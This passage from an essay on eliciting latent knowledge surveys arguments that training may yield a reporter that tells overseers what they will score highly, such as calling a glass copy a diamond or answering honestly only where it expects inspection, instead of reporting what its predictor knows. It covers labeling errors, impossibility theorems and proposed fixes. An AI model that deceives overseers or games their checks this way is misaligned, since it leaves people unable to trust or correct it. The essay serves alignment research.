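Christiano made a version of this argument in 2020, using the model that predicts what Alice will say. Developers can easily design a score that prefers a model with the added component for describing her thoughts, because the original model doesn't describe them. They can ask for descriptions that are plausible, consistent, and correct wherever they can check them.

The difficulty comes from what Christiano called the instrumental policy, which answers each input x with the y that will get the lowest loss L(x, y). When someone asks what Alice is thinking, this policy gives the account that will sound best to the people who score it. The overseer must be able to compute the score, so the score is accessible information that a good predictor can learn to predict. Any check the overseer adds becomes part of L, and the policy takes it into account.

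In the formal version, the overseer rates a distribution p over possible events after seeing the observations ω, and the rating is r(p, ω). The instrumental policy outputs

argmaxₚ E[r(p, ω)]

where the expectation is over the observations that the AI's model predicts. By that model's own estimate, no other answer has a higher expected score.

The instrumental policy gives the same answers as the human simulator if the score measures only agreement with labels people assign from the video. The two can differ if the overseer sometimes opens the vault as well. A human simulator that reasons only from the video would still answer yes about the glass copy. The instrumental policy would answer no where it expected an inspection and yes elsewhere, so it could pass every inspection it foresaw without being honest in general.

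Telling the truth and imitating the labeler can fit the same labels even when a model understands the world better. In *A problem and three ideas*, Christiano describes honest and instrumental models that share almost all their computation, because both have to work out what will happen. They differ only in the last step, where they extract an answer. Suppose the shared part correctly predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. The honest model reports the blackmail. The instrumental model predicts what the labelers will say after watching the video, and if Alice hides the blackmail well, they will say that nothing is wrong.

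A reader objected that people set up the training and decide what counts as a real answer, so the real answer is ultimately a human answer too. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but replied that honest answers still differ from imitations of human ones because people can be mistaken or manipulated. His example is a model that says "No one entered the datacenter" when an intruder entered and then altered the surveillance logs. The reader pointed out that the same sentence could be a reasonable answer if the only visitor was an authorized employee. It is still wrong in the case of the intruder.

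### Whether the model can predict its labeler

The second premise may fail for a weak model. Imitating a labeler requires information about what people notice, what they believe about cameras and how they use words, and a predictor trained only on data from a vault may have learned little of this. It would then imitate the labeler incorrectly even on some easy questions, and the loss would favor the direct translator.

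Christiano acknowledged in 2020 that a weak model might do much worse with the instrumental policy than with honest answers, because it wouldn't understand the loss well enough to exploit it. He expected honesty to lose this advantage by the time models reached human level. The objection also doesn't apply well to models that learn from human writing, since they are trained largely to predict what people write. During training, a model can also learn from the labels some of what it didn't know about the labeler at the start.

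Developers might deliberately try to keep a model ignorant of people. According to a newsletter summary posted below *A naive alignment strategy*, Christiano concluded that this would help but would be hard in practice. He was also wary of any plan that depends on a capable model not understanding its own situation. The objection therefore holds best for the reporters of weak models, but weak models are the least likely to know something important that their overseers don't.

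### Reporters that fit without simulating anyone

The second premise is also stronger than the argument needs. In the test case, the "human simulator" reasons from the video to an answer as a person would. It doesn't aim to please people, although its name suggests that it does. Other reporters could reason from the video using different concepts and still answer every easy question correctly. To fit the labels, the model only needs a way to get from the evidence to the right answers, whether or not it has any idea who wrote the labels.

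Such a reporter fails on hard questions because training on easy questions taught it to reason only well enough for easy questions, and it never uses the predictor, which may have learned about camera tampering from far more data. The reporter isn't hiding anything, so a stronger motive to be honest would not lead it to report the predictor's knowledge.

Making the reporter use the predictor's internal variables doesn't guarantee correct answers. Suppose there is a scale under the pedestal, and the predictor has a variable for whether something of the diamond's weight is on the pedestal. A reporter could answer "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" by reporting this variable. It would correctly answer yes, no and no in the table's three labeled situations. It would also wrongly answer yes about the glass copy, which weighs the same as the diamond. This reporter doesn't imitate anyone, and it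 reports the variable's value accurately, but it uses the wrong variable for the question.

Gödel's completeness theorem gives a reason to expect many such misreadings. It implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. A training procedure that searches for an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes the labels true can therefore find one that nobody intended.

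A moderate number of labels eliminates most coincidental matches. If a million yes-or-no variables have nothing to do with the diamond, and each has an even chance of agreeing with any given label, about one will still match by luck after 20 labels, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If the reporter can also check whether two variables are equal, there are about 500 billion pairs, and it takes about 39 labels to reduce the lucky matches to one. The scale variable, however, will match any number of labels as long as none of the labeled cases involves a copy of the right weight.

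Christiano and colleagues exclude some other reporters that fit the labels, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it outputs "banana". They expect realistic regularization (techniques that discourage needlessly complex solutions) to rule these out. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it follows a single rule throughout, and that rule in a sense correctly describes how the labels were produced.

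The labels in the doubling example also fit more than one function, yet trained models often generalize well. That honest and dishonest reporters fit the labels equally well is therefore a reason for concern only if training is reasonably likely to produce one of the dishonest reporters.

### The hope that honesty generalizes

Some researchers expect that it won't. In *A naive alignment strategy*, Christiano describes the plan many of them have in mind, which he calls the naive training strategy. Developers train a model on a task, such as making money for its owner, and at the same time on easy questions about the world. He calls honest answering the intended policy.

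This plan requires the model only to use the same knowledge in its answers as in the task, not to explain its decisions. If it buys a stock because it expects the company to announce a merger, it should tell its owner about the merger. If it expects the merger because it has inferred that executives have been in talks for the past month, it should also mention the talks.

The hope, as with the SmartVault, is that training will find a simple way to put the model's beliefs into words. After seven years of talking to machine-learning researchers about alignment, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected some strategy to make sufficiently capable models generalize honestly. Many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the whole project. Christiano had usually avoided the naive strategy because he feared it would produce the instrumental policy, but he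 thought the skeptics should look for the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

An optimist can accept all four premises of the equal-fit argument and still expect honesty, believing that training favors the direct translator when both reporters fit the labels. Christiano saw some reason to doubt this, since a model that already predicts people could reuse that ability instead of building a translation. The equal-fit argument can't settle which reporter training favors.

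## What mistaken labels and perfect labels each allow

The equal-fit argument assumes that every label on an easy question is correct. Real labelers make mistakes, and whether these favor the human simulator depends on whether the model can predict them.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes, which a model can't predict, from systematic ones, which follow a pattern it can learn. Suppose a labeler's finger slips on one question in a hundred, regardless of the question. The right answer is still the most likely label for every question, so a model does best by giving it. Knowing how the labeler thinks wouldn't help the model predict the slips. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on self-improving vision-language models, cites a 2013 result that even substantial noise leaves the best solution unchanged if it is unrelated to the input.

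Suppose the labeler can't tell glass from diamond and calls every glass copy real. A model that can identify the copies and also represents how they look to the labeler can predict these labels. The human simulator will match the labels, while the direct translator will be penalized for correctly reporting that the copies are glass.

### A hundred mistakes in ten thousand labels

Log loss shows how large this advantage is. A reporter that gives probability p to the label that appears pays −log₂ p bits. Suppose an overseer labels 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 of them wrong, while the predictor has the right answer to all of them. If the direct translator were completely certain that each label would match its answer, the first wrong label would cost it an infinite number of bits. It therefore has to allow for a 1% error rate, which means giving the true answer a probability of 99%.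 Each correct label then costs about 0.0145 bits and each wrong one about 6.64:

9,900 × 0.0145 + 100 × 6.64 ≈ 144 + 664 = 808 bits

If the mistakes are random, they also add 808 bits for the human simulator, because it too can only allow for them, not predict them. If it can predict every mistake, they add no bits.

In an intermediate case, all 100 mistakes are about dimly lit videos, which make up 1,000 of the questions, and the labeler gets a random tenth of those questions wrong. A reporter that has learned this pattern can predict the other 9,000 labels with certainty and the labels for dimly lit videos with 90% confidence, for a total log loss of about 469 bits.

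| Mistakes in 10,000 labels | Direct translator that allows for 1% throughout | Best possible prediction of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100, at random | 808 bits | 808 bits |
| 100, at random among 1,000 dim videos | 808 bits | 469 bits |
| 100, all predictable | 808 bits | 0 bits |

A direct translator can also get the same reduction in loss on dim videos by lowering its confidence that those labels will match. It can keep the same answers, since the true answer is still the more likely label. The labels reward a false answer only if the labeler is more likely to be wrong than right on some recognizable kind of question.

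In plain text, 808 bits would store about 100 characters. That is tiny compared with a large network, but it is enough to break a tie, and it grows with the number of labels, to about 80,800 bits for a million labels at the same error rate. A strong enough inductive bias toward the direct translator could outweigh it. For example, if training minimized the length of a model's description plus its loss, it would favor the direct translator when that model's description was more than 808 bits shorter. Christiano and colleagues call the amount of error that such a bias can absorb the "margin of error". They argue that if training would favor the honest reporter on perfect data, it would also do so on data with a small enough amount of error.

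A reporter can also exploit a pattern of mistakes without simulating the labeler in general. It could answer correctly except where a special rule applies, such as calling glass copies real. Listing which 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong takes about 803 bits, so memorizing the mistakes has almost no benefit. The rule about glass is much shorter than that list, so learning it is worthwhile.

### Which mistakes a model can predict

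Human labeling mistakes often follow patterns. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labeling as a form of measurement and divides its error into parts. Some error comes from difficult items, such as the ambiguous sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". Some comes from an annotator's stable tendencies. For example, someone without medical knowledge might wrongly reject the same claim about vitamin D every time. The rest is situational, as when a tired annotator misses a question that they got right before. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three in a dataset in which several annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate. They note that research on label noise often assumes errors are random.

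A model gets the item as input, so it can learn which items people tend to mislabel. It can learn an annotator's tendencies if it can identify who labeled the item, or if most annotators share them. Mistakes caused by the annotator's circumstances look random to a model that gets only the item, but a model's input may also include those circumstances. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* gives the example of a person who presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry on a pedestal. She slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Nothing about strawberries predicts this label, but a model whose input includes the floor of the control room could learn that a banana peel makes a positive label more likely.

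Arbital concludes that, for a sufficiently intelligent system, the best classifier of the labels will always take into account whatever causes someone to press the button. But such a classifier fits the training labels better than one that just looks for strawberries only if the labels contain mistakes it can predict. If every button press corresponds to a real strawberry, the two classifiers fit equally well.

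Overseers may not notice systematic labeling mistakes, because their test labels can contain the same ones. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes experiments that put the same labeling errors into the training and validation sets. The models appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong. If 25% of yes-or-no labels were wrong, a perfect human simulator would score 100% on the validation set and a perfectly truthful reporter would score 75%, so a developer who kept the higher-scoring model would keep the simulator.

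### Labeling only the confident cases

Christiano and colleagues discuss data errors in an appendix to their report. They gave the problem lower priority because they saw several promising ways to avoid or tolerate errors, and because training could still produce the human simulator even with perfect data.

Training would begin with the forgiving loss that Christiano suggested for differences in wording, which penalizes an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. But this loss works badly for forecasts. If the diamond stays in the room, it isn't clear that a forecast of 10% was worse than one of 90%. The reporter could instead answer questions about many specific courses of events sampled from the predictor. Each question would have a definite answer, and overseers could estimate the probability from the reporter's answers.

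With this loss, a mistaken judgment does harm only if the person making it is confident. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest training an AI critic to point out how a judgment might be wrong. If the critic mentions that the stone could be glass, the person may decline to judge, so the question has no effect on training. They think producing such criticism should be fairly easy for a system that can predict both the truth and people's judgments. They accept that people would often decline, as long as people still judge enough questions with an error rate of around one in a billion, or whatever rate the margin of error requires.

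An error rate of one in a billion is hard to achieve and harder to confirm. At that rate, a set of a billion labels has about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, an overseer would have to check about three billion labels with a more reliable method than the original labeling and find no mistakes.

Overseers could tolerate a higher error rate if the reporter needed fewer examples. If 10,000 were enough, any rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough. But Christiano and colleagues warn that some ways of learning from less data would favor the human simulator. For example, a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor may quickly learn to simulate a human by reusing the predictor's information about people. They also expect the honest reporter to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where it is complex compared with the predictor.

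Overseers may not need to take extreme care with every label. If a few mistaken labels determine which of two possible reporters training produces, those labels must strongly influence the trained reporter's answers to questions on which the two would disagree. Influence functions use the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each training example affects a given answer. Overseers could use them to find the most influential examples, then relabel those more carefully or discard them.

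These precautions reduce coverage. If people decline to judge nine questions in ten, the overseer has to ask ten times as many to get the same number of labels. That may be feasible, but the questions that remain will be those about which the critic can't raise a serious doubt, such as whether a door closed on a robber in full view. Most questions about subtle tampering will drop out, though they are the most likely to separate an honest reporter from one that relies on the camera. The more certainty the overseer demands, the further the reporter has to generalize. Discarding influential examples carries a similar risk, since a correct label for a rare kind of tampering may be the most influential one in the set.

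### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues prove one theorem about training labels that contain learnable mistakes and another about perfect labels. They state both using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two additional kinds of node. Circles represent the usual chance variables, squares an agent's decisions, and diamonds the score that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent has the variable's value when it decides.

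In the diagram for the weather example, the square is the AI's answer, and arrows lead into it from the question and the three measurements. Sunshine, which no instrument records, has arrows only to the measurements, so the AI has to infer it from them.

The diagram also represents changes in circumstances. Temperatures might have a mean of 10°C and a standard deviation of 5°C in training, but 20°C and 4°C in reports from a hotter country. Such a change replaces the probabilities at one node, and the arrows show which other variables it can affect. Let Σ be the set of circumstances, or distributions, that developers can use in training. Σ is usually much smaller than the set of all possible circumstances.

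In this framework, an agent is a rule that gives a policy for every distribution, and a policy gives an answer for every question and set of observations. An agent is robustly capable if its policy has the highest possible expected score in every distribution. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, while developers check the AI's answers against another weather station. A robustly capable agent that learns about the fault will stop repeating the gauge's reading and infer the wind from the other measurements or from how windy it usually is.

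A training strategy consists of a score that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data under the distributions in Σ, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. The strategy solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge if the trained agent answers questions honestly and is robustly capable.

### Truthful and honest answers

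The definition of honesty requires two diagrams with the same variables. One describes the world and the other describes what the agent believes about it. Let Pr_world and Pr_agent be their probabilities, let o be what the agent observes, and let Y be the variable that the question is about. The answer a is truthful if Y = a. It is honest if

Pr_agent(Y = a | o) ≥ Pr_agent(Y = y | o) for every possible value y.

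An agent counts as honest only if all its answers are honest.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. If he follows one of their mistaken reports, his decision is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but he wrongly believes they take bribes. When he overrules a correct report, his decision is also honest but false, this time because his model of the world is bad.

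Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of error. Suppose the agent's observations always settle the answer, so that for every o there is a value y_o with Pr_world(Y = y_o | o) = 1. Then there is a threshold δ > 0 such that, if the agent's expected score is within δ of the best possible in every distribution,

argmax_y Pr_agent(Y = y | o) = y_o.

So the agent's best guess is always true, and its honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent can do nearly as well as possible under all such changes only if its model of the world is nearly correct, meaning its probabilities are off by at most some constant times δ. The true value has probability 1 in the world, so the agent must give it a probability close to 1. Once that probability is above one half, the agent can't give any other value a higher one.

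The condition on information is strict, since even linesmen who are right 99% of the time don't meet it. But rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when this condition isn't met. If the first referee were rewarded whenever an infallible video check showed he was right, he would do best to report what he thought most likely, which is the honest answer.

Economists use the same principle in auctions. If the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner receives the object. Friedl and colleagues point out that an honest AI system would have to answer honestly even after training, when no reward depends on its answer. They conclude that such mechanisms don't solve the problem.

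### Mistakes that the agent can learn

To model the labeler, Friedl and colleagues add a node E for the evaluator's verdict, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question and some distribution in Σ,

argmax_y Pr_world(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y Pr_world(Y = y | o).

The verdict the agent has most reason to expect differs from the answer most likely to be true. Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and gives the answers the evaluator would give.

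An answer's expected score is the probability that the evaluator will give the same verdict, so the answer with the highest expected score is the most likely verdict. For example, suppose that a stone is 95% likely to be glass but the evaluator is 97% likely to call it real. The expected score is 0.97 for answering "real" and at most 0.03 for answering "glass". A robustly capable agent will therefore answer "real", even though its model of the world is good enough for it to judge that the stone is probably glass.

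In the detailed version of the theorem in the appendix, this guarantee covers only the distributions used in training, where the agent has to repeat the evaluator's predictable mistakes. The proof doesn't show what the agent will do elsewhere. A reporter that is honest apart from one learned rule about glass copies would also satisfy the theorem, because an agent counts as dishonest if it gives even one dishonest answer.

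The theorem also requires the agent to be exactly optimal. If learnable mistakes affect one training question in 10,000, an agent that is always honest scores within 0.0001 of the maximum, so training that stopped slightly short of the optimum could produce it. This is consistent with Christiano and colleagues' view that a strong enough bias toward honesty could keep an agent honest despite a few mistaken labels.

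### When every training label is correct

Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility theorem, and it applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. With σ for a distribution, the conditions are:

argmax_y Pr_σ(E = y | o) = argmax_y Pr_σ(Y = y | o) for every σ in Σ and every question

argmax_y Pr_σ′(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y Pr_σ′(Y = y | o) for some σ′ outside Σ and some question

So the evaluator is reliable throughout training but would be wrong somewhere else. The theorem also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between the agents that are robustly capable on Σ, meaning that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output any of them. Under these conditions, the strategy may output an agent that simulates the evaluator rather than an honest agent.

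To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two scores. One rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. In every training distribution, the same answers are best under both. An agent that maximizes agreement with the evaluator in every distribution, including those outside Σ, is therefore also optimal in training under the truth score, so the strategy may output it. In σ′, however, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong verdict. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new circumstances but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

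Much of the conclusion follows directly from the assumption of indifference. If training may output any agent that does perfectly on Σ, and an evaluation simulator is such an agent, then training may output the simulator. The proof confirms that an optimal simulator exists even when every label is correct, so any guarantee of honesty has to come from something other than the training scores.

### Where the impossibility theorem stops

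The paper's opening summary is broader than its theorem. According to the summary, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior can produce an honest agent with certainty. But a training algorithm that scores only behavior can still have an inductive bias toward the direct translator. If developers had good reason to believe it had that bias, the strategy would not be indifferent, so the theorem would not apply.

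The theorem also concerns only whether training is certain to avoid the simulator. It doesn't distinguish a procedure that produces the simulator in 99 runs out of 100 from one that produces it in one run out of a million. The second procedure could still meet the criterion for accessible knowledge, which requires an honest reporter with high probability. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular knowledge is inaccessible.

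Some other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The agent and the developers share the same variables, and each question clearly asks for the value of one of them. This sets aside ontology mismatch, where, for example, the predictor represents the world as points in space while the overseer thinks of rooms and robbers. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without shared variables it may be hard even to define an honest answer. The theorem holds even when no translation is needed, so requiring one would hardly restore the guarantee. But it could change how likely training is to find the honest agent, for example by making honesty the more complicated option. The framework also leaves out questions about what causes what.

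Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 are restricted to settings in which the agent's answer affects only its score. In the SmartVault, though, the reporter's answers help decide which plan the system carries out, and so whether the diamond stays. Later work by Ceriscioli and Mohan extends Richens and Everitt's theorem to part of this case. The proof of Theorem 5.2 doesn't depend on the restriction.

Examining the model's internals is another way around the theorem. In the formal definitions, an agent is only a rule that connects circumstances to answers, so two networks that always give the same answers count as the same agent, even if one translates the predictor's variables and the other recomputes the answer from the video. Developers who could look inside might tell an honest reporter from a simulator before the two ever gave different answers, and could build that test into training. Friedl and colleagues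 suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback but don't propose a particular one.

Developers could also try to give the evaluator instruments or assistants good enough to make its verdicts correct in every circumstance, including outside training. An agent that simulated such an evaluator would always tell the truth. Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact of interest directly, though they note that a hidden variable can become observable. For example, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree.

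## How far better labels can extend what is accessible

In the examples so far, the people who label the vault's videos see only what the camera shows, so a reporter can match their labels by reasoning from the video as they do. An overseer could instead get labels from someone who knows more than the video shows. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways of doing this, each meant to fix a failure of the previous one. They frame the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for a plausible situation where a dishonest reporter would do as well in training as an honest one. They reject a strategy if the breaker finds even one such situation, because they want a method that keeps working however capable models become.

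### The person who planned the tampering

A trusted person could operate the vault's actuators by hand, try to tamper with the camera in ways that would fool other people, and then label what really happened. She would know the correct label because she chose her actions to produce that outcome.

Suppose a person looking for weaknesses in the camera's software could think of 100. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds her plan around number 9. An observer who sees the video and the list of actions thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Three weaknesses picked at random would include the one the operator used only 3% of the time. A reporter that simulates the observer therefore gets most of these questions wrong, while the direct translator gets them right whenever the predictor has detected the tampering.

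The breaker answers with a reporter that checks for all 100 weaknesses. The operator's plan uses only ideas that people can have, and the observer could follow it if the operator explained it. A reporter that reasons with human concepts, but more thoroughly than any person, would therefore find weakness number 9 too. Perfect reasoning would take too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues suppose that the reporter does the best it can. In training, it then makes mistakes only where the predictor has also missed the tampering. The direct translator makes the same mistakes, so no label favors it over this reporter.

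This reporter fails when a plan depends on something that no person knows. For example, a stronger system could use an unfamiliar fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocent to people. The predictor has to account for the corruption to predict the picture, but the reporter is limited to explanations that people could think of, and none of them fits.

The operator's labels still help, because they replace a human simulator that misses any trick an observer would overlook with one that misses only tricks outside human understanding. The owner therefore learns about ordinary software attacks no matter which of the two remaining reporters results from training.

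### People with AI assistants

AI assistants could extend what people understand by speeding up what Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", which covers all the usual ways people improve their picture of the world, including reading, experimenting and weighing arguments. An operator could then use the new knowledge to devise and label tampering that nobody could have planned before. A reporter that uses only the original human concepts would get those labels wrong.

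The assistants might be untrustworthy. Researchers have proposed addressing this through amplification, in which a person combines a model's answers to many subquestions, and debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Both are meant to break a hard question into pieces that people can evaluate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such methods succeed and that the assistants honestly explain whatever they find, so a better debate procedure would not answer their objection.

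Christiano and colleagues object that nothing guarantees people and their assistants can reach the predictor's knowledge with the same amount of computation. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the long series of small parameter changes that lower the loss, while people and their assistants learn through changes that they understand. In the paper's example, a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does, as well as predict its shape, could plausibly take much more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold, a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins.

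The goal is a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the original system. Suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, explaining everything it has learned would take 1,000, and the overseer has only 10 units for explanations. If every piece of knowledge takes the same amount of computation to explain, people will come to understand about 1% of what the predictor knows. The surviving reporter reasons as well as it can from the best picture of the world that people reached with those 10 units. It answers every question they can label, but it misses tampering that depends on the other 99%.

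An overseer who cares only about the diamond doesn't need all of the predictor's knowledge, so choosing carefully what to explain would help. But people may not know in advance that an obscure fact about transistors matters to the diamond. The example also leaves open how often explanation is the more expensive process. It shows that an overseer could run out of money before reaching the relevant fact, but one with ten times the budget might reach it.

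### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent finds good models of the world so efficiently, people might use a similar search to find one for themselves. In 2020, Christiano proposed a way to do this called "learning the prior". Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) explains a simplified version, using photographs of dogs as an example.

In a labeled set of photographs D, every husky stands on snow. In an unlabeled set D′, some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on D might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit D. People would find the first much more plausible, even if they had never learned to recognize a husky, because they know that the name of a breed refers to the dog, not the ground.

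Imitative generalization puts this judgment into the training objective. Let z be a set of written instructions for labeling the photographs. The method searches for the z that maximizes

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D.

Prior(z) is how probable a person finds the instructions z before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who accepts those instructions would assign to label y for photograph x. Nobody could make these judgments for every candidate, so developers train models to imitate them. Developers also collect new human judgments as the search moves to new instructions. Once the search has found the best instructions, z*, people use them to label a sample of D′. A final model learns from those labels and then labels the rest of D′.

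So people decide how to extend what D contains to D′, and the final model only has to imitate them on photographs like those it was trained on. In ordinary training, the network's inductive bias determines how that extension is made.

How plausible people find a rule mostly matters when choosing between rules that fit the labels about equally well. If people find the description of the dog 1,000 times as probable as the rule about white pixels, the description starts with an advantage of about 10 bits. If the pixel rule predicted the labels better by only 0.02 bits per photograph, it would cancel that advantage after 500 photographs.

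Christiano had larger tasks in mind. D might contain billions of past events, and D′ might contain questions about the coming years. No one could read all of D, but z could be a few pages of background assumptions, trends and estimates. People would judge whether those pages were plausible and, one event at a time, what they implied, while the search would fit the pages to all the events.

Barnes describes the method as closer to a research proposal than an algorithm. Text has no gradient to guide the search, and some knowledge may not fit into text of a reasonable length. Written instructions containing everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and it is even less clear how to write them for protein folding. Christiano considered texts trillions of words long. Another model would produce them piece by piece, while debating assistants pointed the person to the relevant passages.

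Barnes also considers replacing the text with a neural network plus notes on what its parts detect, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then leave some of the computation unexplained. A blind person, for example, could label a photograph from detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats without working through the pixels. But the notes could be wrong, and a note that calls the snow detector a husky detector fits D just as well as a correct one. To catch the error, people would have to notice that snow alone activates this "husky detector", without any sign of ears or a tail. They would have to choose between two sets of notes, which is difficult in the same way as choosing between two reporters, though here they can inspect the parts as well as the answers.

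Rare failures are another difficulty. A reader of Christiano's proposal imagined a final model that learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same source. If the model gives a catastrophic answer once in every 10N questions on average, it has about a 90% chance of giving none in training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method controls only average quality and that developers would need something else for rare failures.

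### When the better model has no diamond in it

In the vault, z would be a change to how people understand the world, and the search would look for the change that most helps them predict what the video will show next. An operator who adopted that change could plan and label tampering that ordinary science would have been too slow to discover. If the search takes about as much compute as training the predictor, it rules out the reporter that uses only what people could learn by doing science within the budget.

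Christiano and colleagues grant all of this and find another counterexample. They would like the change to add something about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the picture of the world that best predicts the video may not contain a diamond or a robber. This is ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a predictor uses to represent the world and those an overseer uses to ask questions.

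The example of a predictor with one variable for each point in space involves only a mild mismatch, because a variable can still take the value "diamond". If each variable instead gave only the kind of atom at that point, people who adopted the model would have to specify which arrangements of carbon atoms count as a diamond, and whether a chipped stone is still the one they own. If the variables described physical fields, people would first have to specify what counts as an atom. They could calculate the video from such a model without knowing how to use it to answer a question about the diamond, so their only secure labels would again be about the video.

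Christiano and colleagues find examples from physics useful but don't think a mismatch of this kind is very likely. A model might instead predict society from large-scale patterns that never refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches that people would not recognize as more detailed or more abstract versions of their own concepts. They point to large language models, in which researchers recognize some structures and computations but do not recognize many others.

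Christiano's 2021 work on mismatched world models gives everyday examples of how an AI's concepts might differ from people's. An AI might represent parts that join and separate continuously where people count objects in a bag, or classify plants differently where people ask about trees. Translating the AI's concepts into human ones also loses information. If the AI represents bacteria and people have no such concept, the translation can preserve that Alice is coughing but not why.

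He at first thought this loss would be a severe problem, since a plan might use tiny machines that people have no concept of. He later became more optimistic. He reasoned, without being certain, that such machines would harm people only through effects that people can describe, such as a change in the choices they make, and that an AI that planned those effects could report them. He turned his attention to the danger that the machines might corrupt the observations. If his reasoning is right, an honest translation into human concepts would be good enough for many purposes, but overseers would still have to find it.

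People might find the right match between a predictor's parts and familiar objects by studying the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens hand us the program that simulates our universe and the code that turns it into a video of us walking around. Working out the program's rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years. People who could watch it run might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years, and the right match might seem obvious once found. Christiano and colleagues want a procedure that would let people recognize the right match for any model, but they don't have one. Without it, the overseer has to label some cases and search for a reporter that fits them, and the search may again find a simulator.

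### Outcomes and trusted sensors

An overseer can sometimes get a correct label without understanding how the answer came about. Barnes mentions that people can train a model on a question they can't answer if they can settle it with an experiment, though she doubts this would cover everything the model might have learned.

Overseers can correct some labels later. For example, a robber might put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the screen might tear long after the theft. The overseer could then go back and label the old video correctly, but couldn't do this for thefts that are never discovered. Suppose 100 of 10,000 plans involve a theft, and 60 of these thefts are discovered within a year. If the overseer labels every other plan as safe, 40 labels will be wrong, all of them for the best-concealed thefts. A reporter that predicts whether anyone will discover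 a theft can match all 10,000 labels, while an honest reporter will disagree with the 40 wrong ones.

Random inspections avoid this bias. If the overseer chooses at random which vaults to open after the plans have run, a reporter can't limit its honest answers to the plans that will be inspected. The labels are then correct unless a fake passes the inspector's tests. However, they are expensive, and plans too dangerous to try remain unlabeled because someone has to carry out a plan before anyone can inspect its result.

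Other losses don't show up in the outcome of any single decision. Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by comparing two options on an easily measured result. He expected it to use up whatever it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. The company would eventually notice its decline but would have no labels to show which decisions had caused it.

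A trusted sensor can supply labels sooner. The overseer might put an X-ray scanner under the pedestal, keep its readings out of the reporter's input, and use them as labels. A reporter that reasons from the video like a human observer would call a glass copy real, which wouldn't match the scanner's reading. But a reporter that predicts the scanner's reading would fit these labels as well as an honest one, and the two would differ only when a plan made the scanner give a false reading.

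Christiano considered having AI helpers design increasingly sophisticated sensors. If the sensors became complicated enough, predicting what people would infer from them might be harder than translating the predictor's knowledge, and training might then favor honesty. He saw two obstacles. People who don't understand how a sensor works have to ask an AI what its readings mean, and they need an honest answer. Also, even very capable helpers might only be able to build smaller cameras, in which case a model that simulates people's inferences could rely on a rough upper limit on what any sensor can detect. He also found it odd that people should have to build instruments to get information that their model already has.

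### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. If the check succeeds, an overseer can label the proof as valid without being able to follow it or having to rely on a sensor.

The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, produced by an unreleased model, give an idea of how far such labels reach. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

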